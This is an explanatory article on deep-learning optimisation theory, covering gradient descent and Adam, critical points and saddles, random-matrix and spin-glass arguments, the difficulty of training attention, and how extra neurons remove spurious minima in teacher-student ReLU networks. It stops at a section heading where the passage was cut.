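# Why very large neural networks train well, and why attention can be trained at all

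## What gradient training does, and why its success is puzzling

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers start the weights at random values, feed in examples, and let an algorithm change the weights a little at a time until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Image classifiers, translation systems and chatbots are all trained this way, and the largest have billions or trillions of weights. Training works far more reliably at that size than older theory would suggest. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that neural networks optimise and generalise better than classical approaches can guarantee or explain.

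### Loss, gradients and Adam

The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. Once the training data are fixed, the loss depends only on the weights, so it forms a surface, called the loss landscape, in which each weight is a horizontal direction and the loss is the height.

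Gradient descent is a way of going downhill on it. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists the slope in the direction of each weight, and each step moves all the weights against it:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. The rule uses only the slope at the current point, not the shape of the loss farther away.

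Computing the exact slope would mean running the whole training set for every step, so in practice each step uses a small random batch. For example, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the model with 7 billion weights, each batch held 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens, which works out to some 930,000 steps for the main run. The slope from a batch is right on average, but each one differs from the exact slope. This error is called minibatch noise, and the method that uses these noisy slopes is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

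Most large models use a refinement, Adam. For every weight it keeps a running average $m$ of the recent gradients $g$ and another, $v$, of their squares, and it divides one by the root of the other:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g, \quad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2, \quad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

A weight whose gradients are always tiny therefore still moves at a reasonable pace. *OLion* (2026) gives typical settings for a 7-billion-weight model, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, so the averages reach back roughly ten and twenty steps. AdamW, the common version, also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Newer recipes replace it in part. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) trained their weight matrices with a variant of Muon, a newer optimiser, and kept AdamW for the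 input and output tables. All of these methods use only slopes, so the worry about getting stuck still applies.

### Critical points, in a network with two weights

A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero, so plain gradient descent stops there. It may be a global minimum, where the loss is the lowest the network can reach, or a spurious minimum, where every small step raises the loss although lower loss exists elsewhere. It may also be a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

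Second derivatives can help distinguish minima from saddles among the points where the gradient is zero. The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the point is a local minimum. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle. If some are zero and the rest have the same sign, the eigenvalues don't settle which it is. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the curvature in the most steeply curving direction, and it limits how large a step gradient descent can take without becoming unstable.

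Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, use a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two weights and computes $y = w_1 w_2 x$, and its only task is to output 1 when $x = 1$. With a squared-error loss,

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2, \qquad \nabla L = (w_1 w_2 - 1)\,(w_2,\; w_1).$$

The gradient vanishes in two cases. One is $w_1 w_2 = 1$, where the loss is zero. These points are global minima and form the two branches of a hyperbola. The other is $w_1 = w_2 = 0$, where the loss is ½. The Hessian there has eigenvalues +1 and −1, so the origin is a saddle. The loss falls if both weights move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions.

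This two-weight example already shows much of what people see in real training. If the weights start at (0.01, 0.01) and the learning rate is 0.1, the loss falls by less than one per cent in the first 20 steps, because each weight's slope is proportional to the other weight and both slopes are tiny. This early flat stretch is called a loss plateau. By step 70 the loss has almost vanished. If the weights start at exactly (0.5, −0.5), they move into the saddle and stay there, though even a tiny change off the line they follow would eventually let them escape.

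The minima also differ in sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. At each point on the hyperbola, one eigenvalue is zero, because the loss doesn't change along the curve, and the other is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The sharpness is therefore 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), although both points fit the data perfectly.

### Why a local search ought to get stuck

Optimisation theory is strongest for convex surfaces, which are bowl-shaped. Between any two points, a convex surface never rises above the straight line joining them. It has no spurious minima, and gradient descent with a suitable step size reaches the bottom. The two-weight network's loss surface is not convex, because halfway between the perfect solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) it rises to a saddle with a loss of ½. *Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2017) explains that for non-convex problems, the usual methods are typically guaranteed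 to reach a critical point, but not any particular kind.

Bad critical points can be extremely numerous. *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, by Auer, Herbster and Warmuth, shows that this is true even for a single neuron with $d$ inputs, a logistic output (which squashes any number into the range 0 to 1) and a squared-error loss. With $n$ training examples, the loss can have $\lfloor n/d \rfloor^d$ distinct local minima. Ten examples with two inputs each can produce 25, and 10,000 examples with 1,000 inputs each could produce $10^{1000}$. The construction relies on the logistic function being nearly flat at both ends. If an example has a very large input, its loss dips where the weight is close to zero and is nearly flat everywhere else, so adding the example creates a new minimum and leaves the existing ones in place. Doing this along each of the $d$ axes multiplies the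 counts.

The examples in this proof are contrived so that no weight setting fits them all. Auer and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, a single neuron has only global minima when some setting fits every example exactly. This is an early hint of why size might help, since a bigger network can fit more data exactly, but their theorem covers only one neuron.

Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of two hidden units and one output unit, all simple on-off switches, can classify a given set of examples correctly (theorem restated in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, 2026). Roughly, this means nobody knows a method that stays fast on every such problem as the problems grow. The theorem concerns the worst case, and real images and sentences need not be the worst case. Still, according to *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016), worries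 of this kind played a major role in shrinking the field, as many researchers moved to models that need only convex optimisation.

Yet training mostly worked. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the loss of trained networks along a straight line through weight space, from the random starting point to the final weights. If the landscape were full of traps, the line should have crossed some, but in most cases the loss decreased smoothly. The results were broadly similar for all seven models they tried, including digit classifiers and a recurrent language model. However, a convolutional image network had one low barrier near the start, and a generative model had a second, bad minimum that SGD had not come near.

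The experiment's designers acknowledged an obvious weakness, that they had picked networks already known to perform well. A smooth line also doesn't make the search easy, because finding the line requires knowing the answer. Spurious minima do exist, and *Local minima in training of neural networks* (Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu, 2016) constructs datasets whose loss landscapes contain strongly suboptimal ones. The puzzle is why training on ordinary data, with networks of ordinary (now enormous) size, so seldom ends in them.

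### Two meanings of "overparameterised"

The usual short explanation for why large networks train well is that they are overparameterised. The word has two meanings, and an argument that is sound under one can fail under the other.

One meaning is that the network has more weights than training examples. *Fit without fear* (2021) gives the intuition that fitting each example exactly is one equation, each weight is one unknown, and a system with more unknowns than equations generically has solutions. These solutions form surfaces whose dimension is at least the number of weights minus the number of examples. The two-weight network has two unknowns and one equation, so its solutions form a curve. Such a landscape is not convex even close to a solution. The points (1, 1) and (1.25, 0.8) both have zero loss, but their midpoint does not. This happens however close the two points are, because the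 curve bends. *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) starts from this observation and builds a convergence theory that does not require convexity.

The other meaning is that the network is wider, with more units in its layers, than the target function requires. This can be made exact in a teacher-student setting, where a student network learns to copy a teacher network whose weights are known. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, gave the teacher $M$ hidden units and the student $K \geq M$. They preferred this definition to comparing the number of weights with the number of samples, because they considered that comparison poorly justified for non-linear functions. Their student sees a new example at every step, so it can be wider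 than necessary even when the examples far outnumber its weights.

Another drawback of weight counts is that adding weights doesn't always let a network compute new functions. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) illustrates this with linear networks, where stacking layers adds weights but $w_1 w_2 x$ computes the same functions as $wx$.

The distinction matters a great deal for language models. Walsh and colleagues trained OLMo 2 7B on 4.05 trillion tokens, 3.90 trillion of them in the main pretraining stage and the rest in three short finishing runs whose weights they averaged. That is roughly 4 trillion tokens for 7 billion weights, or about 570 tokens per weight. The model is trained to predict each token, so each can reasonably be counted as a training example. Neighbouring tokens are far from independent, but even if only one in a hundred counted, the examples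 would still outnumber the weights by more than five to one. The same opening words also continue differently in different documents, so no weight setting could bring the loss to zero.

OLMo 2 is not unusual. Huang and colleagues collected 257 base models whose developers state both the number of weights and the number of training tokens. Among dense models (those that use all their weights on every token), the median was 1,040 training tokens per weight for models with 1 to 10 billion weights and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. Some earlier models had far fewer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 and Gopher, two large models from the start of the decade, at about 1 to 2, and Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 model, at 20. None of these figures is below 1. Yet the claim that language models have vastly more weights than training tokens still appears, for instance in *Sparse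 Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026). It probably carries over from image classification, where Goldt and colleagues note that weights can outnumber samples by a factor of up to about 100.

So theorems that assume more weights than data do not apply directly to the main training run of a modern language model. Some of what they describe may still carry over, but showing that needs a separate argument. It is harder to say whether language models are wider than their task requires, because nobody knows the teacher. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) suggests that confidence in scaling assumes the opposite, that today's models are still too small for the complexity of language.

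### Learning where to look

Language models raise another puzzle. They are transformers, networks built around attention layers, in which each token collects information from other tokens as a weighted average, with weights computed from the tokens themselves. Training must therefore teach the layer both which tokens to weight heavily and how to use the information it collects, and each seems useless without the other. If the network's later parameters make no use of the collected information, giving more weight to the useful token does not lower the loss. If the layer weights all tokens equally, the useful token contributes only a small part of the average.

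*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) reduces this to a task simple enough for proofs. The network reads a string of symbols of any length and must report whether one particular symbol, unknown in advance, occurs in it. One attention layer averages the symbols and one output layer reads the average. If the output layer is ideal but attention is uniform, a string of 50 symbols that contains the target once scores −0.96. The correct answer is +1, and a string without the target scores −1. If the output weights are all zero, the network gives −1 for every string wherever it attends, so the gradient for the attention weights is exactly zero. The two-weight network has the same difficulty at its saddle, where each weight's gradient is zero because the other weight is zero.

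Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that training only the attention layer fails for at least one target symbol, whatever the fixed output weights are, and that training only the output layer over fixed attention also fails. Starting from uniform attention, taking one gradient step on attention and then fully training the output layer fails too. Training succeeds when it takes one step on the output layer and one on attention before returning to the output layer.

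Training also fails in experiments. Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, trained a small recurrent translation model with attention to copy its input. When every input was a reordering of the same 40 words, some of the 20 training runs never learned to copy. When they drew the 40 words from a pool of 60, every run succeeded. The model can express the solution in both cases. But with the same 40 words in every sentence, a model that still attends uniformly has no way to learn which input word goes with which output word, and so no way to learn where to attend. So attention does not train reliably on all data, and the puzzle is why it does on real text.

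### Three questions that often run together

"Large networks train well" can mean that training reaches a low loss, that it does so quickly, or that the trained network does well on new data. Evidence for one of these does not establish the others.

A proof that a landscape has no spurious minima bears on whether training can reach a low loss, but it doesn't settle how long that takes, as the plateau of the two-weight network shows. Goodfellow and colleagues ended by asking why large models are still slow to train when obstacles are so scarce. They suspected poor conditioning (curvature that differs greatly between directions) and noise in the gradient.

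Low training loss does not imply success on new data either. *Fit without fear* points out that networks can often fit arbitrary data easily, and arbitrary labels contain no pattern that would help predict new examples. In language model pretraining, the training loss is a better guide to performance on new data. The pretraining mix for OLMo 2 7B held 3.90 trillion tokens and the main run was the same length, so the model read its text about once. Nearly every passage was new to the model, so the falling training loss already measured performance on fresh text from the same sources. It did not measure performance on other kinds of text, or on tasks that the sources do not contain.

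## The argument that high dimensions turn traps into saddle points

One popular explanation for why training seldom gets stuck is that traps become rare as the number of weights grows. Leaving zero eigenvalues aside for now, a critical point is a minimum only if every eigenvalue of the Hessian is positive, because the loss falls in the direction of any negative one. If each of $d$ eigenvalues were independently positive with probability $p$, the chance that all were positive would be $p^d$. With $p = ½$, that is 1 in 1,024 for ten weights and about $10^{-301{,}030}$ for a million.

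The count points in a sensible direction, but eigenvalues are not independent.

### Eigenvalues that repel each other

The simplest stand-in for a Hessian is a random symmetric matrix, a square table of numbers drawn from a bell curve and mirrored across the diagonal. Dean and Majumdar (2008), in *Extreme Value Statistics of Eigenvalues of Gaussian Random Matrices*, worked out how often all $N$ eigenvalues of such a matrix are positive. For $N = 2$ the exact chance is $(2-\sqrt{2})/4$, or about 0.15, where independent signs would give 0.25. For $N = 3$ it is about 0.025 instead of 0.125. For large $N$ it falls as

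$$P_N \sim \exp\left(-\tfrac{\ln 3}{4} N^2\right) \approx \exp(-0.27\,N^2).$$

The $N^2$ comes from repulsion between eigenvalues. The probability density of a set of eigenvalues contains a factor $|\lambda_i - \lambda_j|$ for every pair, so two eigenvalues rarely lie close together. Physicists picture them as equal charges on a line that repel each other while a spring-like force pulls them all towards zero. These charges normally settle with about half on each side of zero. Making every eigenvalue positive requires squeezing all the charges onto one side, and the energy this takes grows with the number of pairs, which is proportional to $N^2$.

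At $N = 10$ the formula gives about 1 in $10^{12}$, compared with 1 in 1,024 if the signs were independent. The formula overestimates the probability because it keeps only the largest term. The curve that Dean and Majumdar fitted to their simulations adds a term proportional to $N$ and gives roughly 1 in $10^{14}$.

### Why the height of a critical point matters

A critical point on a random surface does not have this kind of Hessian, however. Bray and Dean (2006), in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, studied Gaussian random surfaces, whose heights follow a bell curve and vary smoothly from place to place. The diagonal entries of the Hessian on these surfaces share a common random part, so all the eigenvalues can move up together. The probability of a shift large enough to make them all positive falls exponentially in $N$ rather than in $N^2$,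 so the share of critical points that are minima falls only as about $e^{-N}$.

| Model of the curvature | Chance that all $N$ eigenvalues are positive | At $N = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent signs | $2^{-N}$ | 1 in 1,024 |
| Gaussian random surface | about $e^{-N}$ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| Random symmetric matrix | about $e^{-0.27N^2}$ | about 1 in $10^{12}$ |

The last two rows use large-$N$ formulas, so their values at $N = 10$ are rough. In all three models, minima are exponentially rare among critical points, but how rare they are varies enormously between models.

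Bray and Dean's more useful result is that the size of the common shift depends on how high the critical point lies, so low points tend to have more positive eigenvalues. Below a critical height, typical critical points are minima. Just above it, the typical share of negative eigenvalues is about $0.6\,\delta^{3/2}$, where $\delta$ is the fraction of the way from the critical height up to the surface's average height. A tenth of the way up, about 2 per cent of directions lead down, which is some 19,000 directions in a million dimensions. *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields* (2025) describes a similar order near the bottom of such surfaces. Under certain conditions, the lowest layer contains only minima, the next adds saddles with one downhill direction, the next adds saddles with two, and so on.

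If the loss landscape of a neural network were like this, gradient descent would encounter saddle points at high loss and minima only at low loss.

### Looking for the pattern in real networks

In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014), Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues tested the prediction on small neural networks, which they trained on handwritten digits and photographs shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. They used Newton's method, which uses the Hessian as well as the gradient, to look for critical points near the training paths and, for the digits, near random weight settings. For each point they recorded the error and the share of the Hessian's eigenvalues that were negative. The points lay close to a curve on which this share rose with the error, as the theory predicts.

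They argued that saddles can still make training hard, because many are surrounded by flat regions that slow it dramatically and can be mistaken for minima. They designed an optimiser that takes larger steps in directions of weak curvature, whether the curvature is upward or downward. On a network with seven hidden layers that learned to compress and reconstruct digits, SGD stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. Switching to the new optimiser reduced the error to 0.57, compared with a previous best of 0.69.

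The measurements themselves may not show what they seemed to show. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, pointed out that Newton's method can stop where the slope is not zero. Its step is $-H^{+}\nabla L$, where $H^{+}$ is an inverse of the Hessian that ignores directions of zero curvature. If the gradient lies entirely along such directions, the step is zero however steep the slope. Frye and colleagues illustrate this with

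$$f(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{4}x^4 - 3x^2 + 9x + 0.9y^4 + 5y^2 + 40,$$

whose only critical point is at $(-3, 0)$. From many starting points, a practical version of Newton's method settles near $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$ instead, where the slope is about 3.3.

As a control, they tested the method on a linear network, whose critical points are known exactly. It found them and recovered the correct relation between loss and negative curvature, provided the cut-off for a "zero" gradient was strict enough. When they made the same network non-linear, no run showed the sudden speed-up that marks arrival at a critical point, and the final gradients were many orders of magnitude larger. Yet a plot of loss against negative curvature closely resembled the earlier published ones. The rising curve may reflect how curvature changes as the loss falls, but it is weak evidence about critical points.

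### The spin-glass model and its assumptions

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to derive the pattern from the network itself. They considered networks of ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. The output of such a network is a sum over all paths from an input to the output, and each active path contributes its input value times the product of the weights along it. Several simplifications turn this sum into

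$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{\Lambda^{(H-1)/2}} \sum_{i_1,\dots,i_H=1}^{\Lambda} X_{i_1 \dots i_H}\, w_{i_1} \cdots w_{i_H},$$

where $H$ is the number of layers of weights, $\Lambda$ is the number of distinct weights and the $X$ are random numbers. Physicists already knew this formula as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins.

The simplifications are drastic:

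- Each path gets its own independent random input value. In a real network, every path that starts at the same input carries the same value.
- Each path is active with the same probability, whatever the input. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, call this somewhat unrealistic and note that it essentially makes the network linear.
- The network has few distinct weights, spread evenly over the paths. With 100 inputs, 500 hidden units and one output, the model replaces 50,500 weights with about 224 distinct values.
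- The squares of the weights add up to a fixed total.

The correct labels also drop out of the formula, so the surface is the same whatever the network is supposed to learn.

Under these assumptions, results proved for spin glasses apply. As $\Lambda$ grows, critical points with only a few downhill directions all lie in a band between the lowest possible loss and a level called the energy barrier, at $-2\Lambda\sqrt{(H-1)/H}$. Above the barrier, almost every critical point is a saddle with many downhill directions. Within the band, minima vastly outnumber saddles. Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that SGD on large networks ends in a similar band, where the minima are all about equally good.

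To check this, they trained 1,000 networks at each of five sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden units, on scaled-down images of digits. After rescaling, the final test losses clustered more tightly as the networks grew, much as they did in simulated spin glasses. But tight clustering shows only that large networks end up at similar losses, not that those losses are close to the lowest possible. The match with spin glasses is also looser than the similar clustering suggests, because the networks had a single hidden layer, so $H = 2$, and with $H = 2$ the spin-glass surface has no spurious minima and no band.

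The spin-glass team knew the assumptions were a weakness, and Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015) asked in *Open Problem* whether anyone could drop some of them. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020) removed the restriction to ReLUs in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* and reported that the results exposed both strengths and weaknesses of the spin-glass approach.

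### How gradient descent leaves a saddle

Even if gradient descent mostly meets saddles, it still has to escape them. Near a saddle, each step multiplies the displacement along a Hessian eigenvector by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. Displacements shrink in directions that curve upward and grow in directions that curve downward.

In the two-weight network, the eigenvalues at the saddle are +1 and −1, so with a learning rate of 0.1, a displacement in the downhill direction grows by a tenth at each step. It takes about 121 steps to grow from one millionth to 0.1, and about 266 steps from one trillionth. The starting displacement affects the escape time only through its logarithm, so even a tiny one is enough. Weak curvature slows escape far more. If the negative eigenvalue were −0.001, growing from one millionth to 0.1 would take about 115,000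 steps.

Frye and colleagues cite a general result that gradient descent almost surely converges only to critical points without negative curvature. The result doesn't limit how long this takes. Simon Du and colleagues showed in 2017 that, without noise, the time can grow exponentially with the number of saddles. Suppose descent must pass a row of saddles, each with a different escape direction. While it is near the first saddle, its displacement along the second saddle's escape direction keeps shrinking. If that displacement shrinks twice as fast as the displacement along the first escape direction grows, the second saddle takes about twice as long to escape as the first, and the third takes twice as long again. At that rate, passing thirty saddles takes about a billion times as long as passing the first.

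A fresh random push at each step breaks this chain by keeping the displacement from shrinking below the size of the noise. Minibatch noise can have the same effect if some of it points in the escape direction. There are proofs that saddles can be escaped in polynomially many steps, but *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) points out that these proofs cover only strict saddles, which have at least one direction of strictly negative curvature.

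### Why dimension alone is not enough

The number of minima can grow exponentially with the dimension $N$ even as their share of all critical points shrinks. In Bray and Dean's calculation, the average number of minima on a random surface depends on the region's width in each dimension. Below a critical width there are almost surely none, and at twice that width there are about $2^N$.

The share of critical points that are saddles also doesn't predict where training ends, because gradient descent doesn't pick critical points at random. It leaves saddles and stays in minima, so it can end in a minimum even if saddles outnumber minima by a billion to one. The result of training then depends on whether the minima it reaches are good.

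On spin glasses, the minima that gradient descent reaches are only fairly good. Choromanska and colleagues found that descent gets trapped at roughly the energy barrier. To go lower, it would have to climb out of one minimum and into another, and that climb grows with the model's size $\Lambda$, so the time needed grows exponentially. They also proved that finding the global minimum becomes harder as the model grows. By contrast, Sun and colleagues note that practitioners can often train large neural networks to a global minimum. High dimension makes the end point of descent on a random surface predictable, but it does not bring descent to the bottom. The ease of training must therefore come from something that networks and their data have and random surfaces lack.

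Real Hessians also differ from random ones. Dauphin and colleagues found a large cluster of eigenvalues near zero, and Choromanska and colleagues reported many near-zero eigenvalues at the minima of large networks. Part of the reason is that a network with more weights than training examples has curves or surfaces of perfect solutions, along which the loss is flat. Even the global minima of the two-weight network would therefore fail a test that requires every eigenvalue to be positive. When many eigenvalues are at or near zero, counting signs is little help in telling whether a downhill path exists, because that depends on how the loss changes farther away.

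### A surface without traps that is still hard to descend

In a September 2026 paper, Furman and colleagues separate the two ideas completely. They study tree tensor networks, in which each node combines the vectors it receives from its branches and passes one vector towards the root. A node's output is linear in each incoming vector when the others are held fixed, as $xy$ is linear in $x$ and in $y$ separately. If the tree is a single chain, the result is a deep linear network, and the two-weight network is the smallest example.

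Branching makes these networks much more capable. If the vector (1, 0) stands for 0 and (0, 1) stands for 1, a node can store the truth table of any logic gate, so a tree can compute any logical formula that uses each input once. One such formula is parity, which is 1 when the number of 1s among the inputs is odd. Kearns had already proved that methods that learn only from averages over the data, as full-batch gradient descent does, cannot efficiently learn the parity of an unknown subset of the inputs. Like ordinary neural networks, tree tensor networks can therefore represent some targets that gradient descent cannot learn in a polynomial number of steps.

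Yet the loss landscape has no bad traps, in the following sense. Call a weight setting minimum-norm if no other setting that computes the same function has a smaller sum of squared weights. In the two-weight network, (1, 1) is minimum-norm and (10, 0.1) is not. Furman and colleagues prove three things, whichever target the tree is learning, provided that some setting of its weights represents the target exactly:

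- Every local minimum that is minimum-norm is a global minimum, with zero loss.
- From any other imperfect setting, a continuous path leads to a strictly lower loss without ever going up.
- Every critical point that is not a global minimum is rank-deficient, meaning that at least one connection in the tree carries less information than it has room for.

The saddle of the two-weight network fits the third result, since both weights are zero there and no signal passes through the network. The minimum-norm condition is less restrictive than it sounds, because gradient descent with infinitesimal steps preserves it. Furman and colleagues verified the first and third results in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

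They suggest that parity is hard because of very flat saddles. For a tree with $n$ inputs, they consider setting every weight to ½. The network then outputs ½ for both "odd" and "even" on every input, which amounts to guessing. This point is a saddle, but within a small distance $r$ of it the loss can fall by at most a constant times $r^{n/2+1}$, because an incomplete set of inputs gives no information about parity. Each of the $n/2$ outermost nodes reads two inputs, and if even one of these nodes ignores its inputs, changing the others does not lower the loss. The loss therefore falls only through products of at least $n/2$ small changes.

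With 32 inputs the exponent is 17. If the loss fell exactly as $r^{17}$, continuous gradient descent would take about $4 \times 10^{12}$ units of time to move from $r = 0.1$ to $r = 1$. At an ordinary saddle with curvature −1, covering the same distance takes about 2.3 units. Flat saddles like this one are not strict, so the polynomial-time guarantees do not cover them.

This is evidence about one point on the surface. Furman and colleagues do not show that training on parity passes near that point, and they only conjecture a general link between flat saddles and hard targets. Their other result is firmer, and it counts against any explanation of easy training that relies only on the absence of traps. Such an explanation would apply equally to parity, which gradient descent cannot learn efficiently, and to the targets it learns well, so a full explanation must also include what is special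 about practical targets.

The theorems do not apply directly to ordinary networks. They assume a squared-error loss averaged over all possible inputs instead of a finite training set, a target that the tree can represent exactly, and a tree without loops. Furman and colleagues show that spurious minima can appear when these conditions are relaxed. Ordinary non-linear networks have such minima, and training a small network sometimes ends in one.

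## How extra neurons remove traps in small networks

Researchers understand traps best in the teacher-student setting, because there they know the lowest possible loss. A student at least as wide as its teacher can copy it exactly and reach zero loss, so a run that settles above zero has failed to find the best solution.

In the most studied version, both networks have a single hidden layer of ReLUs and simply add up the units' outputs. With $M$ teacher units and $K$ student units, the loss is

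$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\left(\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x) - \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{ReLU}(v_m \cdot x)\right)^2\right],$$

where the $w_i$ are the student's weight vectors and the $v_m$ the teacher's. Each input $x$ is a list of independent draws from a bell curve (a Gaussian input), and the teacher's vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The average $\mathbb{E}_x$ runs over all possible inputs instead of a training set, and its value is called the population loss.

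This loss has an exact formula. For Gaussian inputs, the average product of two ReLU outputs depends only on the lengths of the two weight vectors and the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v \cdot x)\right] = \frac{\|w\|\,\|v\|}{2\pi}\left(\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta\right).$$

Differentiation gives the gradient and the Hessian with no sampling error, which makes it possible to tell a true minimum from a place where training is just slow. This is very hard to do in a practical network.

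### Traps at equal width

In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) proved that this simple problem has spurious minima when student and teacher have the same width, for every width from 6 to 20. They ran gradient descent until the gradient had almost vanished, and kept the points where the loss was clearly above zero and every Hessian eigenvalue was positive. A tiny gradient does not prove that an exact minimum lies nearby, so they bounded how fast the curvature can change. This let them show that the loss is higher everywhere on a very small sphere around the point than at the point itself, so there must be a minimum inside the sphere. They checked the inequalities by computer with guaranteed precision.

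Training also ends in these minima more often as the teacher and student grow together. Out of 1,000 random starts at each size, 0.3 per cent ended in a spurious minimum with 6 units in each network, 34.6 per cent with 10, 89.7 per cent with 17 and 94 per cent with 20.

The 6-unit trap shows what goes wrong. Five student units lie close to five of the teacher's vectors. The sixth points the wrong way, with a component of −0.60 along the remaining teacher vector. It can be stable there because a ReLU is half linear and half symmetric:

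$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}z + \tfrac{1}{2}|z|.$$

A unit that points against its teacher vector gets the $|z|$ half right, since $|-z| = |z|$, and only the linear half wrong. The other five units make up for the linear error by each leaning 0.31 towards that vector, so the six components along it add up to 0.94, close to the teacher's 1. The student has learned nearly all of the function, with a loss of about 0.025 compared with 3.9 when all its weights are zero. But any small move towards the correct arrangement raises the loss.

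Students slightly wider than the teacher got trapped much less often. With 17 teacher units and 18 student units, 20.9 per cent of runs ended in a trap instead of 89.7 per cent. One extra unit helped less as the networks grew, and with 19 teacher units and 20 student units, 49.1 per cent of runs still ended in a trap. With two or more extra units, Safran and Shamir found no traps in networks of up to 20 units, although they noted that traps might still exist at larger sizes.

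### Splitting a neuron

Widening a narrow network at a spurious minimum, without changing what it computes, shows why an extra unit helps. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) describes how to do this when the activation, the function each hidden unit applies to its input, is smooth.

1. Choose a hidden unit with incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weight $a$. It contributes $a\,\sigma(w \cdot x)$ to the output, where $\sigma$ is the activation.
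2. Replace it with two copies that have the same incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weights $a'$ and $a''$, where $a' + a'' = a$. The output is the same for every input, and so is the loss.
3. The gradient is still zero, because each copy's incoming weights receive only a multiple ($a'/a$ or $a''/a$) of a gradient that was already zero.
4. Now move the copies apart in some direction $u$, shifting one copy's incoming weights by $tu/a'$ and the other's by $-tu/a''$, where $t$ is small.

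The two shifts cancel to first order, and what remains is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}t^2\left(\frac{1}{a'} + \frac{1}{a''}\right)\sigma''(w \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)^2.$$

The narrow network could not make this change, because moving its single unit also changed the output to first order, which raised the loss. If the new term reduces the remaining error for some direction $u$, the loss falls and the former minimum has become a saddle. Giving $a'$ and $a''$ opposite signs reverses the sign of the term, so a change that raises the loss with one division of $a$ lowers it with another. So, except in degenerate cases, some divisions give a saddle. Others may still give a minimum, and Ding and colleagues worked out which. They also proved that splitting a unit at a saddle always gives another saddle.

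This matters even if no neurons are split during training, because the wider network's loss landscape already contains a copy of every trap in the narrower one. Splitting a neuron shows whether that copy is still a trap.

For ReLU students, Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, proved that adding one unit can turn a spurious minimum into a saddle under two conditions. The student must be no wider than the teacher before the unit is added, and the lengths of its weight vectors must add up to at most $M$. Then at least one unit, with weight vector $w$, can be split into two with weights $\alpha w$ and $(1-\alpha)w$ to give a saddle for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. They could not prove that all minima meet the length condition, so they tested it with students and teachers of equal width, at every width from 6 to 100,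 using 500 ordinary starts per width and 100 from very large weights. Every spurious minimum they found met the length condition, and splitting any of its units gave a saddle.

The same paper shows that extra width also has a drawback. When student and teacher have equal width, the perfect solutions are isolated points, one for each ordering of the units, and the loss around each is bowl-shaped, with curvature of at least 0.09 in every direction. With even one extra unit, two student units can share a teacher vector in any proportion, so the solutions form continuous lines. The loss is then not convex in any neighbourhood of a typical solution, and the gradient can be far smaller than one would expect from the remaining loss. An extra unit may therefore help training avoid a trap but slow its final approach to a solution.

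### Traps that survive an extra unit

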